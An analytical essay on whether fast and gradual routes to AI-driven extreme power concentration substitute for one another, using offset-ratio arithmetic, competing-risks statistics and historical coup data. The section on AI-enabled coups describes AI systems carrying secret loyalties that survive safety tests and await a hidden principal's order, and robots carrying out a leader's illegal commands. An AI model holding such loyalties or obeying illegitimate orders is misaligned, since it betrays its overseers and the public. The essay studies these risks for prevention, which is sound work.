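# Whether fast and gradual routes to AI power concentration substitute for each other

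## Takeoff speed and the ways power could become concentrated

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group of people makes all the important decisions about the future. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause this, because AI systems may come to do the work for which rulers, generals and company heads have always needed many other people's cooperation. They describe two broad routes. A small group could seize power suddenly, through a coup or by using a commanding technological lead, or it could gain control gradually as everyone else loses wages, bargaining power and a clear understanding of what is happening. The speed of AI progress affects both routes, possibly in opposite directions.

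### What counts as extreme

Power is already very unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, Rose Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But nobody holds close to all power. No country accounts for more than about a quarter of world GDP, and no company for as much as 1%. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, and its revenue equals about 0.6% of world GDP. That overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys.

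Hadshar doesn't specify how many people make up the "small number of people" who would hold power in the extreme case. Published estimates set the cutoff at about 20 or 25. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, counts an outcome as extreme if fewer than 20 people control approximately all of the world's resources. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions instead of a headcount: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power severely disempowers the majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

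These definitions can give different results for the same world. If a hundred people ran everything permanently, Stead and Hobbs's definition could count that as power concentration, but the Forethought note's would not, although the note also assigns a big chance to concentration that falls short of its threshold. This difference probably matters more for slow routes than for sudden ones. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that scenarios with more outright power grabs might leave a handful of people in control, while less extreme ones might leave a fairly broad set of organisations in power. A definition based on a strict headcount would miss some of the less extreme scenarios.

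### Takeoff speed, timelines and diffusion

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months and a slow one many years. The definition starts from AI research because systems that can do it can help build successors that are better still at research. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. They disagree about how fast it would run, and some expect shortages of hardware or data, or diminishing returns to research, to hold it back for a decade or more.

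*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares the two best-known scales from older writing on takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and called minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is extremely rapid by historical standards. An eight-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but could be slow or fast on Christiano's, depending on how much AI had already changed the economy when it began. Two people who both say a slow takeoff is safer may therefore have quite different scenarios in mind.

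Speed matters to the distribution of power because people and institutions do not speed up as technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. At that rate, a four-year presidential term would see forty years of technological change, and voters would get one chance to react to it.

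Takeoff speed is often confused with timelines and diffusion. Timelines concern when advanced AI arrives. The Forethought note, for example, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Diffusion is how fast companies, governments and households put AI to use once it exists, which can vary widely. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much shallower change than rebuilding a factory.

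The three don't have to occur together. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could improve very fast inside a laboratory while the wider economy barely changes. Outsiders would then have little idea what the laboratory had. AI could also improve gradually and spread immediately, transforming the economy without any jump in ability.

Whether one project can pull far ahead of its rivals depends mostly on takeoff speed, while whether ordinary people lose their economic leverage depends on diffusion, because AI can't replace workers until it is deployed. The claim that a slower takeoff raises the gradual danger therefore assumes that AI spreads through the economy and the state during the extra years. If regulation or public resistance prevented that spread, a slower takeoff would do little to increase the gradual danger.

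Timelines are harder to separate from takeoff speed. Researchers at Forethought expect that the later AI research is automated, the slower the takeoff will be. One reason is that if improvements in AI are hard to achieve, AI both arrives later and improves more slowly. Another is that several feedback loops could drive an intelligence explosion, and the fastest, in software, will probably be automated before the slower ones in chip design and chip production. But later arrival also changes other things, such as which country leads in AI, so an estimate of how risk varies with timelines is only indirect evidence about the effect of takeoff speed.

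### Sudden routes

A route is a distinct way in which extreme power concentration could come about, and a sudden route involves a discrete seizure of power. For example, a country's armed forces might come to rely on autonomous weapons, and the company that makes the software might have secretly made it loyal to the company's chief executive. The executive could then use the weapons to seize power without winning over a single soldier. This would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the many human supporters a coup used to need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the extreme case, in which one person directs millions of superintelligent systems.

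The other main sudden route is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses to. The idea entered the debate through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asked whether the first project to build superintelligent AI could use its lead to take control of the world. He argued that the answer depends on takeoff speed, since in a fast takeoff the front-runner could get too far ahead to catch before any other project had begun its own. An actor with such a lead could, for instance, forcibly stop every other AI programme, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes.

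Neither a decisive strategic advantage nor a coup is enough by itself to produce extreme concentration of power. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would most likely be a country or a company, and a country that dominated the world could still be a democracy with millions of voters. A coup would give its leaders control of only one government, and no government today makes all the important decisions. The 80,000 Hours profile says there might still be "a long path" from a power grab over one institution to control over the future. The most direct sudden path to extreme concentration is for a few people to take over a state or company that already has, or soon gets, a commanding lead. Takeoff speed could affect the takeover and the lead by different amounts.

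### Gradual capture and gradual disempowerment

Gradual capture is the concentration of power through the slow loss of other people's leverage, with no single moment of seizure. The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors are only months behind. Afraid of losing to China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and a presidential attempt to block an Apex merger is quietly dropped after the council's AI models forecast economic collapse. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its partner firm could seize control outright but don't need to, because they run the systems that draft the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information everyone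 else receives.

The story illustrates how a fast takeoff could lead to a gradual concentration of power. AI improves very rapidly in 2029, but Apex takes years to gain control because its rivals' own intelligence explosions followed too closely for it to break away. Power could also change hands suddenly during a slow takeoff. Stead and Hobbs list hacking and the forcible seizure of AI systems as instantaneous ways of acquiring power, separate from any intelligence explosion. A plotter could try either during a slow takeoff, provided that the military and government ministries were already using the AI systems. The speed at which AI improves is therefore distinct from the speed at which power changes hands. There are reasons to expect seizures in fast takeoffs and gradual capture in slow ones, but this is an empirical claim that needs evidence and does not follow from the definitions.

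Gradual capture also differs from gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) introduced as a term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, whether or not any group gains control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen: AI displaces people from work and economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to drive culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and nobody has to plan this or profit from it in the end. For example, every company board might hand its decisions to AI because its competitors have, until no board is really deciding anything.

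Gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration overlap heavily, according to a footnote in the 80,000 Hours profile, because the forces that could disempower all humans could also disempower nearly all of them and leave a few in an extremely strong position. But gradual disempowerment includes outcomes in which every human has lost power to AI systems, whereas extreme power concentration, as Hadshar defines it, always leaves some humans in charge.

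If a slower takeoff prevented a coup but led instead to a world that no human controls, the probability of extreme power concentration would fall, but most people would still lose their say. Someone who mainly fears a tyrant and someone who mainly fears the majority becoming powerless could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the slowdown helped.

### Whether the total depends on speed

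A slower takeoff plausibly makes the sudden routes less likely, since rivals have longer to catch up and governments have longer to notice a plot. But it might also give automation, wealth and biased information more time to weaken everyone else's leverage before anyone finds a remedy. The net effect on the total risk of extreme power concentration depends on the offset ratio, which is the share of the risk removed from one route that reappears in the others. If the ratio is below one, a slower takeoff reduces the total risk. If it is exactly one, the total stays the same, and if it is above one, the total rises.

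Very little has been written on this directly. The closest is the Forethought note, which estimates the chance of extreme power concentration for each of three AI arrival dates and calls a slower takeoff "somewhat protective against coups". It also identifies a risk from later arrival, separate from gradual capture. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more likely China is to gain the decisive advantage, and the note rates extreme concentration as more probable under Chinese dominance than under American. The note varies timelines throughout and lets takeoff speed change with them. By its own account, it is rough, and the same exercise on another day could easily have ranked the dates differently.

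An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, compares takeoff speeds, but for AI risk in general. It argues that many small steps, each with a small risk, may be no safer than one large leap, and that people may dismiss warnings as alarmist when each step passes without disaster. It still concludes that a slow takeoff is safer overall. *No Fast Takeoff*, an undated essay on a personal website, is closer to the substitution claim. It argues that a unilateral fast takeoff is less likely than many suppose and that the risks of a slow one are greater, partly because AI-run corporations would raise the value of capital relative to labour. It does not estimate how the two compare.

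In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar favoured measures that help against several routes to power concentration at once, such as public fact-checking tools and access to frontier AI for legislatures and courts. She thought narrower defences against power grabs were helpful but could backfire by shifting the probability of a takeover from one actor to another without lowering the overall risk.

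## What substitution means and when it leaves the total unchanged

Substitution occurs when a change that makes one route to extreme power concentration less likely makes another more likely. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show when substitution would cancel out the benefit of a slower takeoff. Their probabilities are illustrative, not anyone's forecasts.

### The total-risk formula

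Suppose that takeoff will be either fast or slow, and call the chance of a fast one p. Let F be the chance of extreme power concentration by any route in a fast world, and S the chance in a slow world. The total risk R is then:

R = pF + (1 − p)S

This rearranges to R = S + p(F − S), so cutting p by ten percentage points changes the total by a tenth of the gap between F and S. Speed therefore affects the total unless F equals S, in which case changing p makes no difference.

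Suppose that in a fast world the chance of concentration is 25% by a sudden route and 5% by gradual capture, so F is 30%. In a slow world the chance is 5% by a sudden route and 20% by gradual capture, so S is 25%. Each route's figure covers only the cases in which that route concentrates power first, so adding them doesn't count any case twice. Now suppose p falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Sudden risk | Gradual risk | Total risk |
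|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 15.5% | 26.5% |

Sudden risk falls by 8 points and gradual risk rises by 6, so the offset ratio is 6/8, or 75%, and the total falls by only 2 points. Someone who tracked only coups and decisive leads would see risk fall by about two-fifths and call the slowdown a success, while someone who tracked only gradual capture would see risk rise by more than half.

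The ratio stays at 75% however far p moves, because moving fully from the fast world to the slow one removes 20 points of sudden risk and adds 15 points of gradual risk, and a smaller shift scales both changes by the same fraction. But the ratio is very sensitive to the chance of gradual capture in the slow world. If that chance were 15% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 50% and the same shift in p would cut the total by 4 points. At 25%, the ratio would be 100% and the total wouldn't change. At 30%, the ratio would be 125% and the slower takeoff would raise the total by 2 points. Few people could say with any confidence whether the right figure is nearer 15% or 30%, yet whether slowing down helps depends on it. An exact match between F and S would also be a coincidence, unless something ties them together.

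The formula holds F and S fixed while p changes. This assumption fits a forecaster who lowers p after learning that AI research is harder to automate than it looked. It fits a deliberate slowdown less well. A government that slowed AI by putting all development under one authority would lower p, but it would probably change S too, because a slow world with a single AI authority differs from one with twenty competing companies.

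### Three mechanisms

An offset can arise through pre-emption, through a shared parameter or through displacement.

A successful coup pre-empts gradual capture because a group can take all the power only once. Blocking the coup therefore leaves the world exposed to gradual capture. Smaller versions of this occur when democracies collapse. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, including 55 military coups and 27 executive takeovers, in which an elected leader undermines democracy from within, most often by manipulating or abolishing elections. In Egypt, a coup may have pre-empted an executive takeover. Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in June 2012, gave himself broad powers by decree within months and replaced key generals, judges and prosecutors. The army removed him in July 2013. If Morsi was on his way to an executive takeover,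 stopping the army would only have changed how Egyptian democracy ended. As Svolik points out, nobody will ever know. Historical records show only which route succeeded first, not what would have followed if it had failed.

A shared parameter is a single condition that makes one route more likely and the other less likely. Takeoff speed could be one, since a slower takeoff gives rivals more time to catch up with the leader but also gives automation more time to spread. The strength of an elected government may be another. In Svolik's account, democracies fall to coups when their governments are too weak to withstand organised force, and to executive takeovers when their leaders have accumulated enough power to subvert institutions. A reform that strengthened the executive might therefore make coups less likely and executive takeovers more likely, though Svolik's counts don't test this directly.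 Unlike pre-emption, a shared parameter raises the gradual risk even if nobody would have attempted a coup.

Displacement occurs when weakening one actor strengthens another that it used to hold in check. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make a company's power grab harder but an official's easier. Hadshar described this backfire to Qureshi. The added risk from the second actor could fully cancel the reduced risk from the first, even without counting gradual capture.

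Some links between routes work against substitution. 80,000 Hours worries that power grabs, concentrated wealth and interference with public understanding could reinforce one another. Great wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier to set up, and control of a leading company or government makes it easier to amass wealth and steer what people learn. If these links are strong, a measure that prevents extreme wealth from building up also prevents some coups, so the offset ratio is negative.

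### The limit on pre-emption

Of the three mechanisms, pre-emption is the easiest to analyse, because its size follows from the probabilities. Let f be the chance that someone would seize power suddenly, and g the chance that gradual capture would happen if nobody had seized power first. Assume for now that the routes are independent, meaning that whether one would happen gives no information about the other. Power becomes concentrated if there is a sudden seizure, or if there isn't one and gradual capture follows. The total risk is therefore:

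f + (1 − f)g

If f and g are both 15%, the total is 15% plus 85% of 15%, or 27.75%. If the sudden route is removed completely, gradual capture can occur in every world instead of only 85% of them, and the total is g, or 15%. Removing 15 points of sudden risk therefore lowers the total by 12.75 points, because the probability of gradual capture rises by 2.25 points. Those 2.25 points are the worlds in which both routes would have succeeded, which have probability f × g. Dividing by f gives an offset ratio of g, here 15%.

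This limit is low, because pre-emption between independent routes gives back 75% of the risk removed only if gradual capture is already 75% likely. Someone who believes it is that likely has a good reason to think that preventing coups achieves little, but someone who puts it at 15% does not, however sure they are that ambitious people will look for another way to gain power.

Pre-emption also explains only a small part of the 75% offset in the worked example. In the fast world, 75 of every 100 cases avoid a sudden seizure, and gradual capture occurs in 5 of those, a rate of 6.7%. If a slower takeoff cut the sudden risk from 25% to 5% and changed nothing else, 95 cases would avoid a sudden seizure, and gradual capture would occur in about 6.3 of them at the same rate. The figure in the example is 20. Pre-emption accounts for little more than 1 point of the 15-point rise, or about 4 points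 at the slow world's higher rate. The rest must come from the shared parameter or from displacement. Anyone who believes in near-complete substitution therefore needs evidence that a slow takeoff makes gradual capture much more likely, beyond the effect of pre-emption.

The independence assumption could be badly wrong, though. Without it, the offset ratio is q, the chance of gradual capture in worlds where the sudden route would have succeeded if something hadn't blocked it. Removing f lowers the total by f(1 − q), and q can be much higher than g if the same conditions make both routes more likely. Weak institutions are a plausible example. A legislature that can't stop a coup may not be able to stop a few companies from slowly absorbing its functions either. Svolik found that in democracies, poor and stagnating economies raise the risk of both coups and executive takeovers.

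But shared causes produce a large offset only if they are very strong. Suppose institutions are weak in half of all possible worlds, and each route has a 25% chance of succeeding where they are weak and a 5% chance where they are strong. Each route still has a 15% chance on average. The offset ratio rises from 15% to only about 22%, because gradual capture usually fails even where institutions are weak. For shared causes alone to raise the ratio to 75%, all of the danger would have to lie in one-fifth of possible worlds, with each route 75% likely to succeed there and impossible everywhere else.

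Something close to that could happen if coups tend to come late. 80,000 Hours suggests that a power grab could be the final step after power has already become very concentrated. Blocking the grab at that point would leave the same few people with the wealth, the AI workforces and the control of information, and gradual capture would probably give them full control anyway. An early coup, before AI had spread through the economy, would have a much lower q.

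q also depends on what blocks the coup. If alert courts and a well-informed public stop it, they may also resist gradual capture, which would make q low. If the coup fails only because a rival company has equally good AI, the public may be no better protected against gradual capture than before.

Since q is a probability, it can't exceed one, so pre-emption can at most leave the total unchanged. A slower takeoff can raise the total only by making gradual capture more likely, through a shared parameter or displacement, in worlds that would otherwise have escaped concentration entirely.

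### Competing risks

Statisticians have studied the same problem, which they call competing risks, for more than two centuries, beginning with causes of death. Each person dies only once, so removing one cause of death leaves people exposed to the others. Eurostat (2021) describes the remaining causes as competing for the space left by the one removed. *Cause-specific measures of life years lost* (Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding, 2013) traces the subject back to a dispute in the 1760s between the mathematicians Daniel Bernoulli and Jean d'Alembert about how much longer people would live without smallpox.

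In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated that an immediate cure would prevent 350,000 American deaths in the following year and cut the death rate by nearly 18%. But the survivors would grow older and become subject to heart disease and other illnesses, so at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added only 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men, or about 3%. The benefit of a cure depends on how long people live before the next cause kills them, so Keyfitz rejected the argument that a cure achieves nothing since everyone dies of something. Ending tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because its victims were often young and would otherwise have had many years ahead of them.

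The comparison with power concentration is imperfect because everyone dies, but power may never become concentrated. Preventing one cause of death can only delay it, whereas preventing a coup might avert concentration permanently. How different the cases are depends on how long the danger of gradual capture lasts. If gradual capture has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, its cumulative chance is about 18% over twenty years and 63% over a century. If the two routes are independent, these are also the offset ratios, so two people who agree on the annual chance could report very different ratios because they use different time horizons.

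Executive takeovers seem to be a persistent hazard of this sort. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) estimates that a new democracy's annual risk of breakdown by coup drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades, but he finds no comparable decline in the risk of a takeover by its own leaders. If gradual capture through AI behaves the same way, surviving the most dangerous years for coups would offer no lasting protection against it.

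Demographers questioned the assumption of independence long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1874 William Makeham objected that calculations of the benefit of eliminating smallpox relied on the unproven assumption that other death rates would stay the same. Keyfitz thought this assumption would usually lead people to overstate the benefit of eliminating a disease, because people saved from cancer, for example, are probably more prone to other diseases than average. In the extreme case, he argued, cancer and heart disease are both just results of cells ageing, so curing either may make little difference and medicine should target ageing instead.

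That extreme case is the best model of a total that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Suppose that power becomes concentrated whenever the economy and the army no longer need most people's cooperation, and that takeoff speed determines only whether this happens through a coup or gradually. F and S would then be equal, and not by coincidence. Slowing AI down would change the route but not the outcome, and the only useful measures would be those that preserved ordinary people's leverage or replaced it with something else. Whether the world is like this is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

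An estimate of the chance of gradual capture can mean two things, which competing-risks research distinguishes. Statisticians call the probability of dying from a cause while all other causes operate "crude", and the probability of dying from it if no other cause existed "net". Andersen and colleagues prefer crude probabilities because they can be observed without assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. The 5% chance of gradual capture in the illustrative fast world is a crude probability, while g in the pre-emption formula is a net one. The two are close when risks are low. But if sudden seizure had an 80% chance and gradual capture would happen in half of the remaining worlds, the crude probability of gradual capture would be only 10%. A forecaster who reports that 10% might seem relaxed about gradual capture while expecting it in half of the worlds that avoid a sudden seizure.

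The benefits of removing risks one at a time also add up to less than the benefit of removing them all. Andersen and colleagues found that Danish men in 2005 lost an average of 10.46 years of life before the age of 85. The years saved by eliminating each of four groups of causes of death separately sum to only 8.7. In the example with f and g at 15%, removing either route alone lowers the total by 12.75 points, but removing both lowers it by 27.75, more than twice as much. Preventing coups is therefore worth more when gradual capture is also being addressed.

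People seem to reason poorly about risks that combine this way. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to avoid all three. The chance of avoiding all three is the product of the separate survival chances, so raising one from 4% to 9% helps more than raising another from 40% to 80%. Participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. The mistake matters less when every risk is modest. For example, adding two independent 15% risks gives 30% instead of 27.75%, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

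### A flat total can hide a U-shape

A model with only fast and slow worlds leaves out the possibility of a medium-speed takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come from making a transition, from state risks, which build up while the world stays in a certain condition. The danger of a decisive lead is mostly a step risk, because it comes from one project leaping ahead of the rest. Gradual capture is closer to a state risk, because each year of automation can reduce people's leverage a little more. If the sudden risk falls steeply during the first few years of extra time and the gradual risk takes much longer to build up, total risk will be lowest at a medium speed, as in this second illustrative example.

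| Length of takeoff | Sudden risk | Gradual risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several months | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Five years | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Twenty years | 5% | 25% | 30% |

In this example, slowing takeoff from months to five years removes 15 points of sudden risk and adds 3 points of gradual risk, an offset ratio of 20%. Slowing it further, to twenty years, removes 5 points and adds 17, a ratio of 340%. Total risk is two-fifths lower at five years than at either extreme. Comparing only the shortest and longest takeoffs would give a ratio of 100% and wrongly suggest that speed is irrelevant.

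At the bottom of such a curve, the ratio for a small change in speed is one, because a little more time adds as much gradual risk as the sudden risk it removes. A forecaster who measured the ratio there could wrongly conclude that speed doesn't matter, when the current speed is the safest one.

Total risk could also be highest at intermediate takeoff speeds. An army needs time to deploy autonomous weapons, so a takeoff lasting months might end before there were enough for a coup. One lasting several years might allow mass deployment while a single project was still well ahead. Taylor and MacAskill's timeline estimates, however, put the lowest risk at the middle date.

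### Equal probability need not mean equal harm

If one route leads to a worse world than the other, takeoff speed matters even when the total stays the same. In the first example, the total fell by only 2 points. If gradual capture is half as harmful as a sudden seizure, each point of gradual risk counts as half a point, and the weighted total falls from 23.75 to 18.75, or by about a fifth. If gradual capture is one and a half times as harmful, the weighted total rises from 33.25 to 34.25. The break-even value for the relative harm of gradual capture is the inverse of the offset ratio. With a ratio of 75%, a slower takeoff reduces expected harm as long as gradual capture is less than one and a third times as bad as a sudden seizure.

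Seizures may be worse because they select for people willing to seize power. 80,000 Hours argues that such people are quite likely to have other bad traits and might actively want to cause harm. People who end up in control through their companies' success haven't been selected in this way, and there may be more of them, with a wider range of values. The selection is imperfect, though, since 80,000 Hours also allows that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

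Gradual capture could be harder to reverse than a fast seizure of power. It comes about through automation, and once AI does all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. A plotter who seized power early would still depend on people's labour, at least until machines replaced it.

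## The view that a slower takeoff lowers the total risk

The view that slower is safer rests on two claims: that extra time makes a sudden seizure of power much less likely, and that the risk of gradual capture doesn't rise enough to cancel out that reduction. The first claim is better developed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025, explains in detail how a seizure might happen.

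### How an AI-enabled coup would work

An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of other people, but fewer than one might expect. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that the outcome of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect to happen. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters who seize a radio station and credibly announce that the army backs them can win over units that would have resisted if they had known how many others also opposed the coup. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

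Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove that obstacle through singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

A singular loyalty is open obedience to one leader. Suppose tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The head of state argues that they should obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out. Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup without superhuman strategic advice, because the plan is so obvious. The head of state wouldn't even need the whole army, since nobody would stop him if 10% of the robots were loyal to him and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

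A faster takeoff has mixed effects on this risk. The Forethought researchers expect millions of AI scientists to advance military technology so quickly that armies would feel intense pressure to deploy it, and an army that rushes is less likely to settle questions of command first. But a takeoff lasting only months might not leave time to field enough robots.

A secret loyalty is hidden obedience to someone outside the proper chain of command. A chief executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army would buy weapons containing the company's AI, which would pass every safety test and wait for his order. In 2025 developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into a model, but the researchers expect more advanced AI to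 hide its loyalties much better.

A faster takeoff makes hidden loyalties in a company's AI harder to detect. Auditors may need AI about as good as the company's own to find a well-hidden loyalty, and if they get it a few months late, they will be further behind the faster the company improves. Projects with about equally capable AI could use it to monitor each other's systems, but if one project were far ahead, the only people able to check its AI would be those who might have corrupted it.

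Takeoff speed matters most directly for exclusive access, which means that a few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI enormously accelerated AI research, a lead of the same few months would mean a much larger gap in ability, and governments might have no defence against the leader's AI except that AI itself.

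The size of the effect depends on how fast the takeoff is. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures speed by how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, happen in one calendar year. At ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead would equal five years of weapons development, which might not be decisive. At 400 years of progress per year, the same lead would equal two centuries, roughly the gap between Napoleon's army and a modern one.

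Some acceleration has already begun. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. After reading a report on the company by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold. A decisive lead would need far more than a doubling, but she adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

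Factors other than speed can also produce exclusive access. Rising training costs could leave only one or two projects at the frontier. A government could also put all AI development under one authority, which the Forethought researchers think could create a lead of many years. A slow takeoff gives governments more time to centralize development in this way.

Exclusive access is also the risk factor least clearly sufficient for a coup. Davidson told Filan it was "a lot less clear" that a leader could succeed with it alone, and that its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into the armed forces. The leader could instead build a private arsenal in secret. One project's AI might do more thinking about weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, but someone would still have to manufacture the weapons. If superintelligent AI can't achieve much with a few automated factories,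 even a very fast takeoff wouldn't make a coup possible until the army had automated. Slowing the takeoff would then remove less risk than one would expect from the size of the lead.

### Warning time and the balance of power

In an early note on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would probably leave AI in many hands. A commercial developer would be likely to license its systems for various uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. In the short term, this would probably preserve something close to the existing balance of power. They also expected concern about AI to spread through society, perhaps gaining as much public support as action on climate change has. They concluded that people should generally push for slower takeoffs when they can.

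Their main worry was unsafe AI, not tyranny. They were unsure whether outcomes with many powerful actors are better overall, and they claimed only a short-term effect on the balance of power. A balance between companies and governments could survive the takeoff and still erode over the following twenty years.

The Forethought note on timelines gives more specific reasons why time helps. Institutions get more warning before they need a solution, and they are more likely to have AI they can trust to help find one. In a slow takeoff, a legislature might have several years in which AI analysts about as capable as human experts could examine military contracts or test how autonomous weapons respond to illegal orders. In a fast takeoff, it might have only weeks before the leading project's AI outclassed those analysts.

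According to the note, extra time helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to stop if they saw them coming. Catastrophic risks are at the top of that list and concentration of power is next, ahead of damage to public understanding and the corruption of human values. One of its authors estimates that coup risk in a dominant United States is about three times as high for the earliest AI arrival date as for the latest.

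Coups fit this argument well. Almost everyone would lose from one, and since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, the Forethought researchers think even powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards. These safeguards, such as using several suppliers for military AI and auditing models for secret loyalties, must be ready before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and a slower takeoff makes that more likely.

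This argument fits gradual capture less well. Many of the steps towards gradual capture would benefit people at the time, for example through cheaper services or higher returns on their pensions. Seeing it coming also requires a well-informed public, and the note predicts that extra time will help less with public understanding than with the problem of concentration of power in general. The note's reasoning therefore supports a large fall in coup risk better than a fall in the risk of gradual capture.

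Supporters of a slow takeoff also disagree about how to get one, and so may disagree about whether to delay AI now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the thinking of OpenAI's leaders, though its two authors don't fully accept it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) On this reasoning, a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because regulators usually respond to technology that already exists. Takeoff is also likely to be slower if AI arrives soon, while a handful of Western companies lead the field and there is little unused computing power for a new system to exploit suddenly. Researchers at Forethought instead expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later.

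### Why power might stay distributed by default

A slower takeoff lowers the total risk by nearly as much as it lowers the risk of sudden capture only if gradual capture remains unlikely even when AI has many years to spread. A sceptic of gradual capture could argue that it will, because competition, wide access to AI and slow human institutions all tend to keep power distributed.

Competition is the easiest of these to observe. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, so a company that abused its position would risk losing customers to a rival. But competition between companies doesn't necessarily protect anyone outside them. If five companies did most of the world's work, their executives and main shareholders might hold most of its power. That could easily be several hundred people, which is too many to count as extreme concentration if the limit is 20. Competition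 is therefore a better defence against extreme concentration than against most people becoming powerless.

Wide access would let people use AI to defend themselves. Filan asked Davidson why others wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a plotter who had it. The Forethought researchers agree that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. They don't expect equal access by default, since companies use models internally for months before releasing them and will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities private. A slower takeoff would make those months matter less, but it wouldn't help people who can't afford as much computing power as a ministry, which could run a million AI lawyers against a citizen's one.

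The evidence for human bottlenecks is strongest in the armed forces. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with defence experts to argue that American military AI is still mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools have greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but they haven't changed how America fights. Entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base hinder wider use. If an organisation with orders to become "AI-first" changes this slowly, courts and ministries might also depend on people for a long time, and those people would keep their leverage.

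However, delays in adopting new technology protect people less in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. A delay that long would outlast any fast takeoff, but the army did eventually give up its horses, and a slow takeoff could leave enough time for similar changes.

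The Forethought researchers suggest that many people would seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity, so removing those opportunities might prevent most coup attempts. Such people probably won't spend twenty years pursuing power another way, which is a reason to expect little displacement. But gradual capture doesn't require anyone to pursue it, so this argument covers only part of the possible offset.

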